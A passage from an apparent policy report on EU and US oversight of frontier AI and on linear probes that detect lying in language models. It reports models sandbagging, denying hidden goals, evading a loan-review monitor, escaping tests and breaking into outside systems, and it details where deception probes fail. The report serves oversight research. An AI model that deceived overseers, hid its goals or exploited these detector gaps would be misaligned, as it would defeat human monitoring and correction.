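Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules, whether or not a developer has signed the code. Article 91 of the Act lets the Commission demand the documents that developers must keep and any other information it needs to assess compliance.

Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself, after consulting a board of representatives from the member states. Under the current wording, in the European Commission's *Article 92*, it can do so when the information it obtained under Article 91 is insufficient to assess compliance, or when it wants to investigate systemic risks, in particular after an alert from the EU's scientific panel. It may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

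Article 93 allows the Commission to require a developer to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". Where necessary, the Commission can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. PPC Land reports that fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

Article 92 allows the Commission to request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", but it does not mention weights or activations. An ordinary API, an interface through which one program sends requests to another, would let the Office send prompts and read the answers. The law firm CMS reported that a draft of the implementing rules also listed model weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model. The final version, the European Commission's *Evaluations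 and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), took effect on 10 August and governs the technical means of access. Such rules can only add detail to a power that the AI Act already grants, so a dispute would probably depend on the meaning of "further appropriate technical means". The phrase seems broad enough to include weights and activations when the Office can explain why it needs them, but no court has ruled on this.

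The Office could get activations in several ways. With a copy of the weights and the code to run them, it could record as many as it liked, but it would have to protect the weights, which are very valuable. Its experts could instead work on the developer's premises. The developer could also build an interface that returns activations for prompts the Office chooses. The weights would stay with the developer, but the Office would need some way to confirm that the activations came from the model on the market and not another version.

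The Office would find it harder to use this access than to obtain it. Even Gemma-2-2B, the small model described earlier, produces about 60 million numbers from its layers for a text of 1,000 tokens. The Office would need a reliable probe or a similar tool to find signs of deception in them. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began. In a statement published with the code, the experts who led drafting of the safety chapter had called for 100 in the AI safety unit alone. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. With help from outside experts, the Office could probably check a method that a developer had already built, which is much less work than inventing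 its own for each new model.

So far the Commission has publicly confirmed only requests for information. The first went out on August 24, and Mätzler notes that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Further requests to OpenAI and Anthropic followed incidents in which their models escaped from tests and broke into other organisations' systems. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, adds that the Office had found the documents the companies disclosed voluntarily to be insufficient. According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), the Commission has also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

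On December 6 the Commission was still assessing the replies, and formal proceedings were reportedly close (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Legal experts have questioned whether the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and both happened during testing. The answer also matters for internal evidence, because a developer may find signs of deception in a version it never releases.

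### A report that finds no deception

Suppose a developer that has signed the code submits a Model Report containing the sentence "our internal analysis found no deceptive tendency". The developer gives this finding as a main reason for judging the risk of losing control of the model acceptable. The report doesn't mention that the developer trained a probe on the activations of one layer and ran it on 5,000 test conversations, or that the probe never raised an alarm.

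The Office could begin with the code. The European Commission's chapter defines a model evaluation broadly, as a technique for assessing systemic risk, so a developer that uses a probe to assess such risk would struggle to argue that the rules on evaluations do not cover it. Those rules require an evaluation to be accurate in the test setting, informative about behaviour outside it, and reproducible.

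Measure 7.3 requires the developer to report how it conducted and scored the evaluation and what access its own and outside evaluators had, and to include at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs. Measure 7.2 requires it to name the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. The single sentence contains none of this information. The code is voluntary, so the Office could not fine the developer simply for departing from it, but doing so would weaken the developer's case that it had met Article 55.

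The Office could then use a request under Article 91 to ask which version of the model the developer examined, what it counted as deception, how many of the 5,000 conversations included an incentive to deceive, and how often the probe had detected lies that researchers had induced. Suppose the developer replies that only ten conversations included such an incentive and that the probe had detected half of the induced lies. If the model had lied in two of those ten, the probe would have had about a one in four chance of missing both, so the original sentence could be literally true and still give the Office very little information.

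The developer might answer that it never measured how often the probe detects lies. Article 91 covers documents and information, and it is unclear whether the Commission could use it to make a developer run a new experiment. But that answer would help the Office argue that the information was insufficient, one of the two grounds for an evaluation under Article 92. If the developer instead gave an incomplete or misleading answer, intentionally or through negligence, the Commission could fine it for that alone.

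In an Article 92 evaluation, the Office could ask for the released model, a version with fewer safeguards, the probe, and the means to record activations. Its request would have to state the legal basis, the purpose, the reasons, the deadline and the possible fines. Independent experts could then prompt the model to lie in ways the developer had not tried and check whether the probe detected the lies. They could also look for deception in the model's behaviour without using the probe.

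If the probe missed most of the lies, the experts would have shown that the developer's evidence was poor, but not that the model was dangerous. Under Article 93, an order to reduce a systemic risk requires a serious and substantiated concern about the risk itself, so a worthless test might not be enough. The Commission could instead try to fine the developer for failing to evaluate the model as Article 55 requires. If the experts found that the model deceived people or hid its abilities during tests, the Commission would have much stronger grounds to require new safeguards. A Commission spokesman confirmed in September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

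### Who decides what counts as state of the art

An advantage of the code's open wording is that its requirements can rise without new legislation. The chapter defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond the practices developers already accept. If researchers found a way to reliably expose sandbagging by examining a model's internals, the existing duty to use state-of-the-art techniques could require developers to adopt it. Developers must also update a Model Report when better evaluation methods give them reason to think their justification no longer holds.

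A detailed rule could have become outdated. If the drafters had required every developer in 2025 to submit an inventory of features from a sparse autoencoder, developers would now be producing inventories that may omit most rare features, as Korznikov and colleagues' experiments suggest. The experts who led the drafting instead proposed regular reviews, perhaps every two years, with guidance from the AI Office in between.

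The opposing view is that open wording lets developers set the standard by which the Office judges them. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that the code lists the steps at which developers must disclose something but leaves them to decide what is relevant. One of her examples is the system card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the company's report on the model's capabilities, tests and risks. According to the card, the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. OpenAI released it anyway and treated the model's underlying alignment, meaning how well its aims match its developers' intentions, as the main safeguard. Martino Lena accepts that such decisions may be defensible but objects that nobody requires developers to present them as judgements that others could contest.

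In an open letter, several civil society groups make the related complaint that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. Uuk reports that the signatories want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims such as evaluation results.

The first view is more convincing for sandbagging than for access to activations. Outsiders can test whether the duty on sandbagging is achieving its purpose. If independent evaluators get much better performance from a model than its developer reported, the developer's techniques were probably inadequate. Outsiders cannot similarly check a developer's decision that its evaluators did not need activations, because they would need the activations to find out what the evaluators had missed. The definition of the state of the art is based on research in general, but much research on the internals of leading models has to come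 from the companies that own them, since few outsiders have access. A developer that publishes little about its methods may therefore face a lower standard than one that publishes a lot.

Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office maintain a public list of the points where developers make such judgements, so that it can compare and challenge their choices. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the companies. The Office could also act without amending the code, because signatories have agreed to interpret the chapter in line with the Office's guidance. It could issue guidance on when evaluators need activations and require developers that withhold them to explain why.

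## United States plans, state laws and bills on frontier AI

The US government treats interpretability mainly as a subject for research. The laws and bills that would bind American developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) rely instead on disclosure, audits and testing. If an interpretability method became reliable enough, laws could rely on it too, and some of the proposals leave room for this.

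### A research goal in the AI Action Plan

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which set out the Trump administration's AI policy in July 2025, describes the inner workings of frontier systems as "poorly understood" (quoted in Insurance Journal, 2025). Engineers know roughly how language models work but often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes its behaviour hard to predict. According to CSET, the plan's stated concern is the use of such systems in national security, where the stakes are high.

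LawAI, a legal think tank, counts three recommendations on the subject in the plan. The first is a technology development programme on interpretability, control (keeping AI systems under human control) and robustness (withstanding attacks), led by DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research. The second, which the think tank IAPS welcomed, would include these subjects in the next national strategic plan for AI research. The third is a hackathon in which participants would look for weaknesses in AI systems. The House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026) adds that the plan advises two other bodies to prioritise the same research: the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds academic science, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests advanced models.

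The plan compels no one to act because, as Breaking Defense points out, it is not an executive order and only makes recommendations. Stephenson, Langevin and colleagues (2025), in *What's Progress and What's Not in the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan*, welcomed its attention to interpretability but warned that it would remain aspirational without funding, staff and clear timelines. Their organisation, the Federation of American Scientists, had proposed measures that would have given developers a more immediate incentive. It wanted federal agencies to favour interpretable AI when buying systems for high-stakes uses, and the government to sign agreements under which specialists would study companies' critical systems.

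There is little sign of dedicated spending on interpretability in the first six months after the plan came out. The House Science Committee's paper, written for a hearing in January 2026, lists what NSF had launched or announced in that time. NSF had offered up to $100 million for a network of remotely operated laboratories and announced a centre to run a shared computing resource. It had also committed $75 million to open models for science, and the chip company Nvidia had added $77 million. None of these is an interpretability programme, though the open models may help indirectly by letting outside researchers study their activations. The Commerce Secretary had given CAISI six tasks, which included testing models for cybersecurity and biological risks and making voluntary agreements with companies, but not interpretability research. The paper is weaker evidence about DARPA, because it does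 not cover DARPA's projects.

### What three states make developers publish

By the summer of 2026, three states (California, New York and Illinois) had passed laws on frontier models. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes these laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

California's law, SB 53, came first. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, each large developer must write, implement and publish a framework that describes how it identifies, assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. These are risks that could lead to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, for example through a new biological weapon or an attack on the power grid. The framework must also cover independent assessments, internal governance, the security of unreleased model weights and the company's response to incidents.

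New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow a similar pattern. Illinois also requires an independent third-party audit, which IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* treats as the law's distinguishing feature.

None of the duties in these accounts requires evidence from a model's activations. A developer must explain how it assesses risk, but it can test behaviour alone. If its framework includes a promise to run probes before each release, it must do so, while a competitor that never mentions probes has no such duty. The laws can therefore make a voluntary commitment binding, but this may also discourage companies from committing to experimental methods.

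FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that California's and New York's definitions of an incident include cases where a model uses deceptive techniques to evade its developer's controls or monitoring. A developer could often recognise such an incident without interpretability. For example, if a model deletes the log of its actions and tells the engineers that the logging software crashed, they can use backups to establish the deception. Monitoring the model's internals would matter more if it left no such trace.

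### The White House accord

Federal oversight has so far depended on agreements with companies and on decisions by the administration. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wrote in August 2026 that the administration was regularly preventing releases of frontier models on unspecified criteria (ARI, 2026). A developer in that position cannot know whether evidence from a model's internals would help its case.

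On September 29, leading developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The commitments are voluntary, and "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House task force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that six companies have agreed: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

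The companies must therefore choose their auditors a month before the standards are due. The requirement to hire an auditor also doesn't settle what the audit will involve. "Internal controls" usually means a company's own procedures, such as who must approve a release, and an auditor can check those by reading records and interviewing staff. To judge whether a model is concealing something, the auditor would need specialists who can work with activations and a developer willing to share the model's activations.

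### Three proposals in Congress

Members of Congress have made three major proposals, none of which has become law. Hashim and colleagues explain that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Who would test models | Government control over models |
|---|---|---|
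| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Independent verification organisations | Power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Approval needed before an advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Federal safety standards, and power to block release |

The original FRONTIER Act describes in detail how private verification could work. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan led that version, which went to committee on July 23 (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Trahan has since revised it, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new bill. The July text covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026), ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

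It requires every large developer to hire a third party each year to audit whether the developer follows its own published framework. The largest developers, those with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, must also hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department to assess whether the framework and the safeguards are adequate.

Suppose a company's framework commits it only to running 5,000 tests of its model's behaviour. An auditor could confirm that the company ran them all and report full compliance. A verifier, unlike the auditor, would ask whether the company had chosen the right evidence. The verifier could object that a model may recognise the tests and behave better during them, and recommend that the company also study the model's activations.

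The developer must give a verifier timely access to "unredacted materials, records, personnel, systems" and any other information reasonably necessary for the assessment. The provisions on reports, audits and verification do not mention interpretability or activations, and they mention weights mainly in the context of preventing theft. A verifier could argue that "systems" includes a running model whose activations it can record. A developer could reply that letting the verifier prompt the model is enough, as it might under the EU's similarly open wording. Refusing access to activations is risky under the July text, because the verifier must describe any material limit on its access in a report that goes to the government and the developer at the same time, and a developer that breaks the access rule faces a penalty of up to $1 million a day.

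Interpretability could also become a requirement through licensing. An organisation applying to become a verifier must submit a plan describing its methods and how it will keep them up to date. The department may grant a licence only if it finds every element of the plan adequate, and must revoke the licence if new technology makes the methods obsolete. Fathom, which supports the bill, praises it for not fixing a single testing method in statute. If one verifier showed that its probes caught deception that behavioural tests had missed, the department could expect the others to adopt equally effective methods.

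Commercial pressure might work against this, because developers choose their verifiers, and a verifier that insists on slow and expensive internal tests may lose business. The July text also makes verifiers immune from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they assessed. However, it requires rules on conflicts of interest, and a verifier can lose its licence if a model it approved turns out to have inadequate safeguards.

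Like the state laws, the July text treats a model's deception of its developer as a reportable incident in some circumstances. FPF noted that an earlier discussion draft had left this out. Under the July text, the deception must be aimed at subverting the developer's controls or monitoring, occur outside a test designed to provoke it, and demonstrate a materially greater catastrophic risk. The developer has 72 hours to report once it learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred.

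One alarm from a probe would probably not meet that standard. A probe that wrongly flags one honest conversation in 100 would produce 10,000 false alarms per million. Repeated alarms during the same task, together with missing logs, would be much more persuasive. The deadline depends on what the developer has learned, so a company that never monitors activations may have less to report than a more careful competitor. To compare the two, a regulator would need to know how thoroughly each had looked for problems.

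The July text also lets the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. If the Secretary has published methods relevant to finding such a risk, the department must first apply them to the case and include the results in its written reasons. If the Secretary had published a method for detecting concealed behaviour, the department would therefore have to use it wherever it was relevant to that finding.

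Senator Adam Schiff's office announced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would require approval before an advanced model is released, so the developer would probably have to produce convincing evidence. If the regulator asked for proof that the model had no hidden goals, the developer would have to prove a claim of absence, the hardest of the four kinds of claim described earlier. The regulator might then never approve a model unless it accepted a search that found no hidden goals as proof, which would be weak grounds for approval.

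The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal use or public release. This could ease one practical difficulty, because evaluators could study activations without the weights leaving the company. Neither Hashim and colleagues' comparison nor the sponsors' announcement, the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), mentions a requirement to study activations. Most of the proposal's measures would take effect after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately.

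### Whether disclosure should come first

Supporters of the state laws argue that governments do not yet know enough to write detailed rules. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) warn that governments may entrench policies that do not work if they act too early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. It trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies check the companies' claims. AEI likewise considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

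This argument is fairly strong for interpretability, because rules that prescribe a tool can become outdated quickly. Disclosure would let a regulator compare results before setting such rules. For example, if three companies reported that their probes detected 50, 70 and 95 per cent of the same set of induced lies, the regulator would learn what was achievable and could ask the first company why it did so much worse. But a general duty to describe how a company assesses risk may not produce these figures, because a company could comply by writing only that it "uses interpretability where appropriate".

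Critics object that this approach leaves too much to the companies. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and other advocacy groups argued that transparency will keep falling short without binding federal standards. They wrote that companies had not been fully open about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models, and that voluntary commitments extend only as far as companies allow. They want the government to set the standards and independent auditors to check compliance. Representative Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, also complains that companies now "write their own rules".

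The objection resembles Martino Lena's complaint about the EU's code, and it is especially strong for internal evidence. A developer that chooses both the method and the results to publish may, even in good faith, judge its own model too favorably, especially when a release is close.

Singer and colleagues accept that SB 53 should not be final and that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models. The harder disagreement is over who should do the checking while the methods are still immature. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a June 2026 opinion article in the Washington Examiner, favours licensed private verifiers because the necessary tests do not exist yet. It argues that nobody can say how much testing is enough to call a system safe, and that a market for verification would attract the money and talent to find out.

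ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* starts from a similar gap, the lack of an independent private market, but reaches the opposite conclusion. It argues that the government should provide the checks first and hand them over gradually if a healthy market develops. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) adds that, with only about five frontier developers, government-run assessments could be faster and more independent.

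The Institute for Security and Technology identifies a weakness in the government testing proposed in OpenAI's federal blueprint. CAISI would have to evaluate each model before release, but it could not block the release, and the developer could release the model if CAISI missed a deadline. The strength of the check would depend on CAISI's staff and tools. A hurried evaluator would probably drop internal analysis first, because running a set of prompts is quicker than building and validating a probe for a new model.

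States could reasonably start with disclosure for interpretability if the law requires enough detail and gives someone the access to check it. For example, a state could require any developer that cites evidence from a model's internals to justify its release to publish how often the developer's method finds problems that researchers have planted, and to let an outside evaluator repeat the test. The state would not have to choose a method. A developer could still avoid the requirement by relying on behavioural tests alone, so the state would also need the power to ask whether those tests were adequate.

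## Detecting deception: probes trained to recognise lying

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether the language model that recommended the more expensive loan deceived the borrower. The most direct way to look for an answer in the model's activations is to use a deception probe, which researchers train on honest and dishonest answers. These probes take little compute to run, and they have done very well in some tests but badly in others. Researchers also still lack confirmed examples of the kind of deception that would worry a regulator most.

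### What counts as deception

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as a systematic attempt to make someone believe something false to bring about some outcome. The bad loan advice might not meet this definition. If the model miscalculated the interest, it made an error. If the borrower had asked it to play a dishonest salesman, it was role-playing, and the borrower knew the pitch was false. Training might also have left the model with a habit of praising fixed rates, whatever the borrower believed. The advice would be strategic deception if the model had worked out that the other loan was cheaper and said the opposite so that the borrower would choose the expensive one.

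Smith, Chughtai and Nanda compare such habits to an opossum playing dead, and strategic deception to a poker player bluffing to make an opponent believe something false. A bad habit can do as much harm as strategic deception, but a developer can usually find it through ordinary testing. A model that deceives strategically might pass that testing, so evidence from its internals would be much more valuable.

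Most researchers study lying, which is simpler than deception, and define a lie as a statement the model believes to be false. They usually infer the model's belief from what it says when it has no reason to lie. Their definition excludes true but misleading statements, such as telling a borrower that a loan has the lowest monthly payment without mentioning that it takes ten years longer to repay.

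### Building a probe

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published the best-known method for training a deception probe in 2025. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Researchers tell the model to pretend to be either an honest person or a deceptive person making statements about the world. They then add the same reply after both instructions, for example "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth". Since the replies are identical, any difference in the model's activations must come from the instruction. The researchers discard the last five tokens of each reply, so the probe is trained only on activations from before the claim is complete and cannot simply learn to recognise true statements.

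They save the activations h of every remaining token at one layer and fit the probe's weights so that its score, w·h + b, is high after the deceptive instruction and low after the honest one. To judge a new response of n tokens, they average the token scores:

s = (1/n) × [(w·h₁ + b) + (w·h₂ + b) + … + (w·hₙ + b)]

The last step is to choose a threshold score above which the probe flags a response. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026), which reproduced Apollo's probe, used 1,000 replies to everyday requests unrelated to deception for this step. If the threshold is set to flag 1 per cent of these replies, only ten exceed it, so a few unusual replies can shift it.

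A probe trained in this way has learned to distinguish an instruction to deceive from an instruction to be honest. It may or may not detect deception by a model that wasn't told to deceive. Its performance also depends heavily on the exact wording of the instructions. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes and found that the choice of instructions accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in performance, compared with less than 6 per cent for the choice of layer, training statements and tokens combined.

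### Apollo's results

Apollo tested its probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, and compared several designs in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), logistic regression, the standard way of fitting the weights described above, was best at separating deceptive responses from unrelated conversations.

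The test sets were much more elaborate than the training statements. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) lists one on role-playing, two on insider trading and one on sandbagging. In the insider-trading scenario, the model acts as a trading bot that receives a confidential tip. If it trades on the tip, its manager asks whether it had inside information, which gives it an opportunity to lie.

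Researchers often measure a probe's performance with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest response. A perfect probe scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. Natarajan and colleagues report that Apollo's probe scored above 0.96 on tests such as insider trading and sandbagging. Apollo reported that the probe caught at least 96 per cent of deceptive responses at a threshold that flagged 1 per cent of ordinary conversations.

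Cooney, Africa and Irving work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. In *Did you lie?* (2026), they could reproduce the 96 per cent detection rate on the role-playing test only by copying an apparent mistake in Apollo's code. The probe judges a response by its average score, but the code had set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens. Once they corrected this, the probe caught only 73.2 per cent of the deceptive responses in that test, which means it missed almost seven times as many as the original figure implied. A regulator who read only the headline result could not have noticed this.

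The false positive rate also needs careful interpretation, because it is measured on ordinary conversations, such as requests for recipes, which look very different from a manager's question about insider trading. A probe that flags 1 per cent of responses to recipe requests could flag a much larger share of honest answers to the manager.

### Where detection falls

*Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025) tests detectors on a wider range of lies. Its seven datasets contain 72,863 lies and honest responses that four open models generated. As *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) summarises the result, probes trained on pairs of honest and deceptive instructions did little better than chance on most of the datasets when the threshold was set to flag 1 per cent of ordinary responses.

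In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) tested seven kinds of probe on four of the datasets. The table gives results from about two-thirds of the way through the layers of Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, an open model from the French company Mistral. The middle column shows results for a standard probe trained on general examples of lying. The last column shows results for a probe trained on half of a dataset and tested on the other half, using activations from just after the model has been asked whether it was being deceptive.

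| What the model lies about | AUROC, general training | AUROC, trained on the same kind of lie |
|---|---|---|
| Its own identity, after an instruction to convince the user | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Whether it knows the user's gender | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| The answer to a hazardous multiple-choice question | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Whether it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.13 | 0.95 |

The last column suggests that the activations usually contain enough information to separate lies from honest answers, but the general probe detects the wrong pattern. A score of 0.13 is far worse than chance and means the probe usually ranks honest answers as more deceptive than lies. Reversing its scores would improve results on that dataset but ruin them on lies about identity, and researchers would need labelled examples to know which version to use. The best layer also varies. On the multiple-choice questions, the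 same kind of probe scored 0.64 at an earlier layer.

Natarajan and colleagues found similar variation with Gemma 2 9B, a small model from Google. Across ten test sets, the AUROC of a probe made with Apollo's instructions ranged from 0.374 to 0.984. The probe often flagged fiction as deceptive. In one case, it also flagged a truthful answer the model gave while playing a Boeing spokesperson, who was asked whether the company knew about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may react when a model departs from what its role calls for, even if the role calls for a lie.

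The researchers recommend building a separate probe for each kind of deception that concerns an organisation. Picking the best probe for each test set afterwards raised the average AUROC from 0.689 to 0.797. In a separate test on artificial data, where the researchers knew the kind of deception in advance, the matching probe beat the standard one in 12 of 16 cases. This advice is useful to a company with a specific concern, such as a sales assistant that exaggerates, but less useful to a regulator who doesn't know what a model might lie about.

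A probe can also have a good AUROC but a useless threshold. Al Zami and colleagues built a probe for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct that had an AUROC of 0.936 on false denials of hazardous knowledge. It flagged none of the 139 lies at the usual threshold, which the researchers had set using ordinary requests. The lies scored higher than most honest answers to similar questions, but still fell below that threshold.

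False denials are hard to detect partly because a lie and an honest answer can use the same words. In 78 of the lies and 112 of the honest answers, Llama's entire response was "I do not know the answer." Al Zami and colleagues tried detectors based on the difference between the model's activations when it plays deceptive characters and when it plays honest ones. On these identical responses, the three main versions of the detector did no better than the best of many randomly chosen activation directions.

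They then gave the model 60 questions it could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as unrecorded details about real places, and inserted the same denial of knowing the answer after each. The average difference in activations between the two sets gave them a direction for knowing the answer while denying it. On the identical responses from Llama, this direction scored 0.793, while nearly all random directions scored no higher than 0.733. It also worked on Mistral and, narrowly, on Qwen. It failed on Gemma, although that test included only 34 lies.

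Al Zami and colleagues also set stricter thresholds, which flagged 1 per cent of the honest answers in each dataset instead of 1 per cent of ordinary requests. None of the six detectors they compared at these thresholds caught more than 47 per cent of the lies on any of the four models. This result more realistically indicates what a probe might achieve on unfamiliar lies than Apollo's 96 per cent does.

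### Larger models and larger probes

Cooney and colleagues tested lie detectors on 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion weights, using instructions that gave the models many different reasons to lie about general knowledge. Detection tended to improve as the models became more capable. An Apollo-style probe had a median balanced accuracy of 0.84, where guessing would score 0.5. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies a probe catches and the share of honest answers it does not flag.

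The results were much worse when the model had been trained to lie rather than instructed to. Cooney and colleagues produced 13 such models. They trained one to treat every user as a woman but deny knowing the user's gender. When a user asked for a French translation of a sentence about going to the bakery, the model used feminine forms. When a user asked directly about their gender, it wrote in its reasoning that it knew the answer, then denied knowing it.

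On these models, the median balanced accuracy of the Apollo-style probe fell from 0.85 to 0.52. A probe applied to the activations after the model was asked "did you lie?" fell from 0.81 to 0.65. A separate language model that read the reasoning did best, at 0.82, but the test favoured it by including only examples in which the reasoning revealed the belief. This excluded the lies that a reader of the reasoning would be most likely to miss.

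*Telling FIBS*, by Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (October 2026), reported far better results in a similar setting. The team, at the research organisation FAR.AI, assembled 163,016 examples and trained a probe that combines activations from six layers and many tokens. In one test, two models each denied having a particular hidden goal, and one of them was lying. With the models' reasoning removed, the probe caught 94 per cent of the lies and wrongly flagged 3 per cent of the honest denials.

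The same study tested whether probes could spot an AI agent secretly working on a harmful side task. On one set of scenarios, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best language model that monitored the agent's actions. The probe was only slightly better, but it took far less compute to run. The comparison did not include monitors that read the agent's reasoning, which may be more effective as long as the reasoning is honest.

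These results show that some earlier failures came from small training sets and simple probes, but not that the new probes can detect deception in general. Hollinsworth and colleagues set out to detect only statements a model believes to be false, so they didn't train the probe to catch a model that misleads a borrower with carefully chosen facts. They also acknowledge that most of their training examples are artificial.

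An auditor may be able to use a probe without full access to the model. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) used *Liars' Bench* to test how a simulated auditor performed with access to different numbers of layers. Access to the layer nearest the output gave most of the benefit. When the auditor faced kinds of lie that were missing from the training data, more layers did not always help, though a larger probe did. If a developer kept its weights private and returned only activations, a few layers might therefore be enough for much of the auditor's work.

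### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

Sparse autoencoder features might seem a better input for a probe than raw activations. If the features correspond to separate concepts, a classifier that uses only the relevant ones should be less likely to pick up incidental patterns in the training data, such as a fictional tone.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested how well sparse autoencoders could detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training data. Sparse autoencoders did worse than simple linear probes. Partly because of this result, the team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

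Other studies give weaker support for the same conclusion. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods achieved similar results on several tasks where sparse autoencoders had at first looked promising. Moustafa and colleagues compared the two approaches on deception, using a version of Gemma, and found little difference.

These tests may favour probes, because researchers already had labelled examples of what they were looking for, while the main attraction of a sparse autoencoder is that it might reveal something nobody had thought to label. However, the experiments by Korznikov and colleagues described earlier suggest that current autoencoders miss most rare features. For a regulator with a specific concern and good examples, a simple probe is the more sensible choice. A company that reports using a sparse autoencoder should show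 that it outperforms a simple probe.

### The missing examples

To say that a probe caught 96 per cent of deceptive responses, researchers must know which responses were deceptive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argue that researchers usually don't know this for strategic deception, because the correct label depends on the model's beliefs and goals.

One difficulty is telling strategic deception from habit. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda discuss a model that other researchers had trained to assess loan applications. The training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured countries more critically, which the monitor did not catch. It might have been planning to mislead the monitor, or it might have acquired a reflex to write harshly about some applicants. Smith, Chughtai and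 Nanda think the reflex is more likely but would want further investigation. If a deception probe did not flag this model, nobody could say whether it had missed a deception or correctly found none.

Another difficulty is that a model may be role-playing when it lies. In a widely used honesty test called MASK, one scenario makes the model a Secret Service agent who must tell the President whether a facility is secure. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro lied, but it also described its ramrod-straight posture and the adrenaline in its veins, as if it were writing a thriller. When the researchers asked it what job the author of such prompts probably had, it often guessed AI safety researcher. A model that treats the President as a fictional character may not be trying to deceive anybody. The same doubt applies to the insider-trading test, whose prompt also gives the model a character to play.

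A prompt can also change what a model believes. After the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, the model was very hard to persuade otherwise. If it had accepted its new identity, "I am Qwen" was a mistake rather than a lie. A test that labelled the statement a lie would mark a probe wrong for correctly classifying it as honest.

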